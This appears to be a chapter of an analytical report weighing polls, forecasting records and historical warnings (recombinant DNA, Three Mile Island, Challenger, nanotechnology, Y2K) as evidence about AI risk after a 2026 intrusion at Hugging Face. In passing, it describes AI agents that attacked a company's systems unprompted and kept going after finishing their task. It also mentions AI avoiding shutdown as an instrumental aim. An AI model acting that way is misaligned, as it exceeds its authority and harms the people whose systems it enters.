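People who forecast AI capabilities accurately might still be wrong about harm. A forecast that agents will soon complete eight-hour tasks doesn't cover whether anyone will run them without supervision, how well other companies will defend themselves, or what the agents will do once they break into a system. Someone could have predicted the hacking ability of the agents at Hugging Face perfectly and still expected far more damage than the agents caused. None of the AI questions scored so far tests such judgements.

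When experts' estimates of harm depend on what AI can do, a mistake about when AI will gain a capability can also make their estimates of harm wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters about human-caused epidemics, and they judged that recent AI capabilities could make such an epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had thought that AI wouldn't cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it did so in early 2025. An expert whose date was five years too late would have underestimated the risk in the years between, even if she was right about how dangerous the capability was.

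Sceptics can reply, with good reason, that the experts on these panels aren't the people raising the alarm. The Institute's standing panel includes economists and policy researchers who have no special knowledge of what AI systems can do, and 57.5% of its experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Cautious forecasts from these experts are not evidence that the people raising the alarm are cautious too.

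People who are alarmed about AI have a mixed forecasting record. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI gave much the same answers as the least worried on 45 shorter-term questions, so the two groups don't seem to have expected very different near futures. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts she had made for 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress that could end in human extinction, and when it graded its predictions for 2025, it estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The charge of exaggerating capabilities was therefore partly true of that group in 2025, and anyone could check this because the group had published its forecasts.

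## What surveys show about public worry and public calm

Surveys about AI in general mostly contradict the usual assumption in descriptions of the dispute over the Hugging Face intrusion, that specialists are alarmed and the public is calm. In the most direct comparison of the two groups, ordinary Americans were more than three times as likely as AI experts to be more concerned than excited about AI.

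### The same questions for experts and the public

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) published the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
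| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

The gap between experts and the public is wide for AI as a whole and for jobs, but it closes or reverses on some narrower questions. 62% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The worries in Pew's summary include impersonation, bias and loss of human connection, but not AI systems acting against their operators' wishes, which happened at Hugging Face.

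Pew Research Center drew its experts from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. These included NeurIPS, a leading research conference, but also the AI in Finance Summit New York and AI and Big Data Expo North America. Pew emailed 7,933 people, and about 13% of them completed the survey. Someone who speaks at a business expo on AI probably makes a living from AI, and 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. The sample may contain very few people who work on computer security or on the dangers of AI agents.

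Men and women also differed, as they often do in surveys about risk. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country, which, given the overall figure for experts, implies that about three quarters of them were men. But even the female experts were more hopeful than men in the general public, at 22%, so the larger share of men among the experts explains only part of the gap between experts and the public.

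### What worried Americans in 2026

Few Americans told pollsters in 2026 that AI didn't worry them, though the share depended on the question's wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80% of the 1,397 adults it surveyed between 19 and 23 March were very or somewhat concerned about AI. In a survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, half described themselves as worried. That survey recruited people online and adjusted the sample to match the population, which is less reliable than choosing people at random.

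Questions about AI's effects produced lower figures. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February how AI would affect society over the next 20 years. Forty per cent expected a negative effect, 16% a positive one, and 31% equal amounts of both. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

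The worried share of the public is therefore between 39% and 80%. "Somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give in a telephone survey, and only 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were *very* concerned. About four in ten is probably a better estimate of how many Americans held a firmly negative view.

Much of this worry is about jobs. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years. In June, 53% feared that it could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). People were calmer about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected fewer jobs, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI would make theirs obsolete. People who worry about AI replacing workers may still have no opinion about an AI agent that breaks into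 a company's servers.

Pollsters asked more directly about loss of control in September and October. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A second Quinnipiac University Poll, published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents.

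In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked Americans to rate several dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. The hacking question covers criminals who use AI as well as agents that nobody told to attack, so the 73% weren't necessarily afraid of another Hugging Face incident. The third who saw a high risk of extinction were rating an outcome to which the median expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 6% chance, from all causes, by 2100. Ordinary people's estimates of extinction depend heavily on how a pollster asks, so their answer is better evidence of dread than of a considered probability.

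### No poll on the intrusion itself

No pollster seems to have asked the public about the Hugging Face intrusion. The closest question is in YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), which asked people in Britain on 25 September how confident they were that AI companies could "control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data". This combines two different problems, an agent that attacks on its own and a criminal who uses a model to steal data, so respondents who trusted the companies with only one of them had no way to say so.

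The claim that the public stayed calm about the intrusion is therefore based on impressions, such as how little people's friends and colleagues talked about it.

Pollsters asked a few general questions both before and after the intrusion, and the answers, which are indirect evidence of its effect, changed little. In February, 63% of Pew's respondents said that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% said it was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a September poll by Politico in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. The word "now" in that title suggests a sudden change, which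 the other polls do not show.

Other polls can't settle the matter. Annenberg finished its interviews on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. Pew's largest survey of the year, which covered more than 42,000 people in 37 countries, ended in mid-May, according to 444's Hungarian news report *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (2026). The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, but the September sample had only 1,277 people, so the three-point rise could easily be chance.

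Public worry about AI in general may therefore have barely changed while the intrusion, the investigators' report and the AI companies' calls for a slowdown were all in the news. In the September poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the companies' calls, which is evidence against the explanation that people ignored the news. People may already have thought that AI was moving too fast, so a rogue agent would have been what they expected. Either way, on general questions about AI, much of the public is closer to habitual worry than to calm.

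### How AI researchers answer

Pew's experts were mostly hopeful, but hopeful people can still see a serious risk of catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About two thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

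The researchers' median probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5%. When the question named humans' inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second answer should have been no higher than the first. Different people answered the two versions, but the size of the difference suggests that AI researchers' estimates also depend on wording, though much less than the public's do. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more willing to respond.

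Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about the reasons for their views. The experts fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that might escape control. Of the whole sample, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

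Many AI researchers accept that the danger is real but are still enthusiastic about the technology. The people most alarmed by the intrusion are a much smaller group, and many of them study AI safety for a living. These surveys therefore don't support a simple division between alarmed specialists and a calm public.

### Does knowledge produce worry?

Field suggested that better explanations of AI safety should start with its basic concepts, which assumes that some experts are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. If so, alarm among the best-informed experts deserves extra weight. An expert who has never heard of instrumental convergence may have no reason to be surprised that agents kept attacking a company after they had the answer to their task, or to wonder what more capable agents will do.

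The other reading is that worried people seek out the arguments. Someone who finds rogue AI plausible at twenty reads about it, makes friends who read about it, and perhaps takes a job in AI safety, while someone who finds it silly studies something else and never learns the vocabulary. This would produce the same pattern in Field's survey even if the arguments had never changed anyone's mind. Researchers can't distinguish between the two readings by surveying each person only once.

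Public polls don't settle whether people who know more about AI worry more about it, because the polls measure knowledge in different ways. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In Annenberg's survey, by contrast, 29% of heavy users of AI expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Using a chatbot teaches people what it's good for, but they could use one every day for years without encountering an argument about loss of control.

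People's own reports of their knowledge are also unreliable. The Rutgers researchers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among daily users of AI, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works, but their average score was 49%, compared with 48% for all respondents and the 50% expected from random guessing.

A good way to test whether the arguments make people worried would be to present them to people who hadn't sought them out. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were fairly close to such a group, and few of them changed their minds after months of debate with worried experts. So the arguments don't reliably make people worried, though they might still worry someone who hadn't already made a forecast to defend.

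Both are probably partly true, and even moderate selection matters. Most priests believe in God, but that is weak evidence that God exists, because people who don't believe rarely become priests. Similarly, alarm among most people in AI safety would be weak evidence that AI is dangerous, even if all of them were clever and well informed. A specialist's reactions are more informative when they differ from one incident to another. If a researcher thought the previous three escapes were minor but the Hugging Face intrusion was serious, her choice of career doesn't explain the difference.

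Selection can also make a group of specialists calmer. In Pew's survey, 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The company staff may know something reassuring, or people who distrust AI companies may avoid working for them. Some employees also leave over such concerns. The Straits Times reported that in September a researcher publicly quit Anthropic because he feared AI could wipe out humanity, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger echoed the warning, putting the chance of that within the next decade at more than 10%. Each such resignation makes the remaining staff slightly calmer on average, even though nobody has been reassured.

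### Smoke in the waiting room

In late August 2026, anyone frightened by the investigators' report could see students starting a new term as usual. This can disturb an alarmed person, and it can also make them doubt the danger, because they would expect someone else to be acting differently if it were real.

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested how people respond when others stay calm. They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. Other students shared the room with two actors who had been told to notice the smoke and keep writing. Only 10% of these students reported it.

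Latané and Darley also tested groups of three real students, with no actors. If each student had been as likely to act as one who was alone, someone would have reported the smoke in 98% of the groups, but someone did in only three of the eight. Each student apparently saw the others hesitating and took their hesitation for a judgement. Those who did not report the smoke mostly thought it was something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two independently decided that it was truth gas, meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

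Later research found the same tendency, but weaker. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined over a hundred results from experiments with more than 7,000 participants. On average, the presence of other people reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise those more quickly as real. It was also smaller when the other bystanders were genuine participants instead of actors told to do nothing. Few people can recognise the danger of an AI incident at a glance, so the smoke the Columbia students saw is a better comparison than a man with a knife.

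Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI for over twenty years, drew on the Columbia experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that even when people have already seen smoke, a fire alarm helps by letting everybody know that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He predicted that no event would do this for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, and that anyone who waited until it was respectable to worry would wait too long.

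He thought specialists would be surprised too. At a conference, he asked a panel of prominent AI figures to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to, and within months researchers made an unexpected advance on it.

Yudkowsky's argument gives people a good reason not to be reassured by public calm about AI, but no reason to think AI is dangerous, because people are also calm when there is no danger. The argument may also be out of date, because by September 2026 people were no longer embarrassed to tell pollsters they worried about AI. The heads of large AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% of Americans thought slowing down would be good, compared with 13% who thought it would be bad.

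The Columbia students who ignored the smoke said they had concluded that it was harmless, so the experiment doesn't explain why many Americans tell pollsters that AI is dangerous and then go to work as usual. But it might explain how people reacted to the intrusion. Someone who read about the break-in and then noticed that nobody at work mentioned it could easily have decided that it was minor, and her colleagues could have concluded the same from her silence.

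Distrust could have had a similar effect. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts OpenAI may be more alarmed by its agents, or may dismiss its admission as a marketing stunt and stop reading.

### Calm when there is little to do

People may also carry on with ordinary life because they see no way to help. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job, told a reporter about the prospect of AI going wrong, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His position is sensible, because reading a 91-page report on the behaviour of AI agents takes most of a day and would leave him with no test to stop or server to protect. Economists call it rational ignorance when people don't learn about something because the knowledge wouldn't change what they do. Constant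 fear also harms the people who are least able to act on it.

Citizens are arguably less helpless than they feel, since they can vote, write to a legislator or support a law. Many seem willing to take the easier steps. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But the poll doesn't show how many would change their vote over the issue, and one person's vote almost never decides an election. Supporting a safety law and otherwise getting on with life may be about as much as most people can reasonably do.

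If so, their behaviour is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, since they would behave the same way if the danger were real. The excuse also doesn't apply to people who can act, such as the OpenAI staff who looked into the alert in June.

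## Past warnings from biologists, engineers and other technologists

People who work on AI agents have only a few years of warnings to judge them by. Biologists and engineers have warned about new technologies for much longer, and enough time has passed to check some of what they said. A warning, or the lack of one, can turn out in four ways:

1. Specialists warned and the harm came, which makes it a true warning.
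2. Specialists warned, people took precautions, and the precautions stopped the harm. This is a prevented harm.
3. Specialists warned of a harm that was never coming, which is a false alarm.
4. The harm came without a warning from the relevant specialists, which is a miss.

Prevented harms and false alarms are hard to tell apart because in both cases there was a warning, people took precautions and no disaster followed. They differ only in what would have happened without the precautions, which nobody observed. This is why people still argue about whether the Year 2000 computer problem was a prevented harm or a false alarm.

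Occasionally a precaution fails in a way that shows whether the warning was right. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. It resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the programme reached only 40 million of about 200 million Americans, and the epidemic still didn't come. Vaccinating a fifth of the population is very unlikely to have stopped a flu pandemic, so this was a false alarm. The vaccination campaign led to some deaths.

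### The cases people remember

Most arguments about specialists' warnings rely on famous cases, which are a biased sample. Investigators search the files for warnings after a disaster, but nobody does so after a project goes well, so warnings seem more accurate than they were. False alarms are more likely to be remembered if they are useful to somebody, such as an industry that opposes regulation. People mostly forget the harmless technologies that nobody warned about, but a critic would have to count those too to work out how readily specialists raise an alarm.

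Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that earlier writers had described as needless regulation, and checked them against later science. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Only four met their definition of a false alarm, which required that regulators had acted and that later evidence gave high confidence that the danger didn't exist. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was plainly false, but they left it out because no government had restricted the vaccine. We also can't infer from these four cases what share of all warnings are false, because the 88 were drawn from complaints about overreaction.

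Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, started from a list of public controversies that another researcher had published in 1977, before many of the outcomes were clear. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, reports that he judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners. The amount of press coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true. Mazur's figure of a little over half may be the best available estimate of how often such warnings are right, though it covers only warnings that became controversies. His book was also one of the main sources for the 88 cases, so Hansen and Tickner probably scored some of the same warnings differently than he did.

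### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), the cancer researcher Robert Pollack heard about the plan in 1971 and worried that the bacteria might carry cancer-causing DNA into the human population. Berg was indignant but backed away from the experiment.

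By 1973 a simpler method had put recombinant DNA work within reach of most laboratories. Scientists kept calling Berg to ask for his materials, and he found that they hadn't thought about the hazards at all. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the dangers. One kind might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other used DNA from viruses that cause tumours. Many scientists protested, but they all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

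In February 1975 more than 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA research. They had almost no data on the risks, but after four days of argument nearly all of them agreed to resume the research, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, issued guidelines in June 1976.

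The public became alarmed only after the press reported on Asilomar. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor talked about Frankenstein, and the city council halted the research for three months. A board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, then heard over 100 hours of testimony and recommended rules much like the national ones. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. Some of the public's worry was about the engineering of human beings rather than escaped microbes. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate, describes a widespread belief that the research was the start of such engineering. The organisers of Asilomar had deliberately left that subject off the agenda.

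Berg had changed his mind by February 1978, when he drafted a second letter pointing out that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. He never published it. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules in 1978 and 1980, and made them voluntary in 1981.

This relaxation is the main reason to call the 1974 warning a false alarm rather than a warning that prevented harm. If strict containment had been preventing harm, some should have appeared once most laboratories stopped using it. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had since done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. They conceded that the people who had seen no risk in 1975 were right. Scientists had also learned that species exchange DNA in nature, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed.

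Scientists involved later disagreed about whether the warning was a mistake. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to call the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Berg and Singer still thought it prudent, because the rules started out strict and loosened as knowledge grew, and Congress never passed a restrictive law. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of AI and might have liked a success story, commissioned a history of the conference. Its summary, MIRI's *New report* (2015), describes the dangers as "effectively nonexistent" but reports that experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. The conference seems to have made laboratories safer in general.

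The people who gave the warning may also have been the wrong specialists to judge it. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, most of the people who did the early experiments were biochemists, who had less experience managing biological risks than microbiologists did. They knew how to join the DNA but had no special knowledge of whether the resulting bacterium could live in a human gut and spread. By 1978, almost all infectious disease specialists thought the usual laboratory strain couldn't do this.

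### Nuclear reactors

Many specialists were calm about nuclear power, while the public was worried. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, completed the Reactor Safety Study. The team mapped out chains of failures that could lead to an accident, such as a pump that doesn't start followed by a valve that doesn't close. They estimated the probability of each failure from whatever records existed, then combined the probabilities. They concluded that reactors posed a very small danger to the public compared with familiar dangers such as fires and air crashes. Slovic and his colleagues later contrasted the study's estimates with laypeople's fears.

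In 1978, official reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure, however, that it understated its uncertainty. Their review wasn't a warning, but it removed much of the reason to feel reassured, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

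On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and later research has found no clear evidence that it killed anyone.

According to Hansen and Tickner, the Reactor Safety Study put the chance of an accident like this at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year that a reactor runs. American plants had by then run for a little over 400 reactor-years, so the chance of at least one such accident in that time ranged from under 2% to 80%. The accident didn't refute the study, but the range was too wide for anyone to know from it whether to expect one. Rasmussen's team included some operator mistakes, although Hansen and Tickner say the estimates ignored human error. The team made little allowance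 for operators who misunderstood an accident and turned down a safety system that was working.

Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer warned about the mistake that operators would make there. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so it wasn't damaged. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both plants' reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. He proposed clearer instructions for operators, but the instructions hadn't reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

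Dunn's warning was true. The public's fear is much harder to judge, because many people expected a disaster that would kill thousands, and no American reactor has caused one. Regulators demanded better training and equipment after 1979, which may have prevented such a disaster. Reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima later released large amounts of radiation. Chernobyl's design was very different from American ones, but Fukushima's reactors used an American design shared by many plants in the United States, which suggests that a large release was possible in the United States too. Americans' response to fear is also easy to exaggerate. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident, utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors, largely because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

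### The Challenger shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its two booster rockets against hot gas, and one of these seals had failed.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, had warned about the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Gas had leaked past the rings on earlier flights, and the worst leak had come on the coldest launch, at 53°F (12°C). The night before the *Challenger* launch, with near-freezing temperatures forecast, the engineers argued that cold rubber might seal too slowly and advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. NASA managers objected that a ring had also leaked on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

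The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. He found a similar spread in estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which weren't involved in the accident.

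| Source of the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman | at least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman was writing after the Challenger accident, which may have made the engineers more pessimistic. But one of the higher risk estimates was based on a count of past failures. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer responsible for protecting people on the ground from stray rockets, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought that experience and special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 for each rocket. The shuttle had two, so its risk per flight would be about twice that.

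NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, the second being *Columbia* in 2003. Exactly two losses in 135 flights is about 260,000 times as likely with a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight as with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The engineers' record on the engines is less clear. No engine failure destroyed a shuttle, so the adviser's upper figure of 2 in 100 was probably too high, although NASA also improved the engines after 1986.

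The managers had drawn confidence from 24 successful flights, but even with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight, there is a 79% chance that all 24 succeed. They made a similar mistake about the seals. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius, and in tests a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because its design has already failed.

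His argument also applies to anyone reassured by the limited damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI intended its agents to do no damage there, so the gap between what they did and what they could have done isn't a safety margin.

The engineers' warning was true, and the public's calm was no evidence against it, because most people's only source of information about the seals was NASA. Feynman thought the worst consequence of the managers' claims was that they encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner, and a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, was among the dead.

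### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology uses materials measured in billionths of a metre. Some scientists suspected that particles this small could harm the body in ways that larger pieces of the same substance don't. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) asked 1,015 American adults and 363 of the country's most cited nanotechnology researchers the same questions.

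In a survey about nanotechnology, the public worried more than scientists about five of the seven risks, including lost jobs, lost privacy and self-replicating robots, while scientists worried more about pollution and new health problems. More than 30% of the scientists thought that health might be at risk, compared with 20% of the public, according to Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007). The scientists were still more hopeful than the public about nanotechnology's benefits, as the AI experts surveyed by Pew were about AI.

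Scheufele and colleagues suggest that the public wasn't worried about health because few people had heard of any reason to worry. Scientists and regulators had been discussing the lack of safety research among themselves, while press coverage was mostly favourable. If so, the public's lack of concern was much weaker evidence of safety than a considered judgement would have been. In Switzerland, however, Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues (2007), in *Risks and nanotechnology*, found more concern among the public than among experts. Their sample was much smaller, with 375 laypeople and 46 experts, and they hadn't chosen the experts at random.

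Later research has partly supported the scientists. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw the kind of inflammation that asbestos causes. Workers would inhale nanotubes, so the study showed a possible mechanism but did not establish harm to people. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the others.

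No wave of illness among the public has followed, but cancers caused by asbestos usually take decades to appear, and many laboratories now handle nanotubes in sealed enclosures. It is too early to tell whether the warning was correct, the harm was prevented or the alarm was false. The scientists had also claimed less than the word "warning" suggests. Dietram Scheufele, who led the survey, explained that they weren't saying there were problems, only that nobody had done the research, which was true in 2007.

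### What the better warnings had in common

Dunn and the Thiokol engineers worked on the equipment that failed. Berg had worked just as closely with recombinant DNA and was wrong, but the danger he feared depended on how bacteria survive outside a laboratory, which he didn't study. When a specialist warns about AI agents, it therefore helps to ask which part of her warning rests on first-hand knowledge. Someone who has read the agents' messages to one another is well placed to judge what they were trying to do, but she may be no better placed than a newspaper reader to judge whether a hospital's network would survive them.

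The better warnings were also specific. Dunn described a stuck valve and a particular mistake by the operators, and the Thiokol engineers named a part and a temperature. But in 1976, flu specialists relied partly on supposed cycles, in which epidemics came every eleven years and dangerous strains returned every sixty or seventy. They couldn't explain why the Fort Dix strain would spread, and it didn't. Berg's warning was wrong even though it described a specific mechanism, but the mechanism allowed other scientists to test his fears, and he dropped them within four years. The mayor of Cambridge's fear that scientists might create a monster was too vague to test.

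It also matters whether the speaker has to answer for the project's success. NASA's managers depended on Congress for money and had to keep to a launch schedule, and Feynman suspected that they exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect their funding. He also said they might have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean they had barely talked to their own engineers. Either way, their reassurance was weak evidence of safety. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the main engines best, yet their estimate of the risk of engine failure was much lower than that of NASA's own engineers. We can't tell from the flight record whether loyalty or knowledge explains the gap.

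Berg and his colleagues asked for a halt to work that they wanted to do. This is good evidence that they were sincere, but much weaker evidence that they were right, because sincere people can misjudge a danger that nobody has studied.

Working for an organisation doesn't have to make someone too calm about its projects. Feynman praised how NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested it as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. The testers' job was to find faults, while a manager who found one had to explain a delay. Such a team's confidence after a thorough search is far better evidence of safety than the confidence of people who have to launch on time.

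A warning doesn't help if it doesn't reach the people making the decision. Dunn's colleagues had his memo for more than a year without sending the operators new instructions. The leaders who handled OpenAI's June alert likewise didn't know what another team had seen in May.

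## Past warnings about computer security

Dunn's warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, but governments and companies heard computer specialists' warnings about the Year 2000 problem and spent hundreds of billions of dollars acting on them.

### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s stored years as two digits because computer memory was very expensive. They expected owners to replace the programs long before 2000, but many owners didn't. Such a program would mistake 2000 for 1900, and might calculate that someone born in 1930 was minus 30 years old. In 1993 the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager warned about this in an article, "Doomsday 2000". By February 1999 the US Senate had a special committee on the problem, and the committee's report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, described a "worldwide collective crisis".

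The Year 2000 problem involved no attacker, so engineers could test for it by setting a clock forward and seeing what broke. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and lifts, to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the forecast to 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The earlier forecast was at least 2,000 times too high. By the time testing exposed the mistake, organisations had been spending money on the problem for about four years.

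Nobody knows exactly how much they spent. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, while the research firm Gartner put it at $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate.

Hundreds of systems failed in the first weeks of 2000, but none of the failures caused serious disruption. Some credit card companies billed customers twice, Medicare payments were late, emergency telephone lines had problems in several American towns, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a while. In one of the worst known cases, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, got mothers' ages wrong, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

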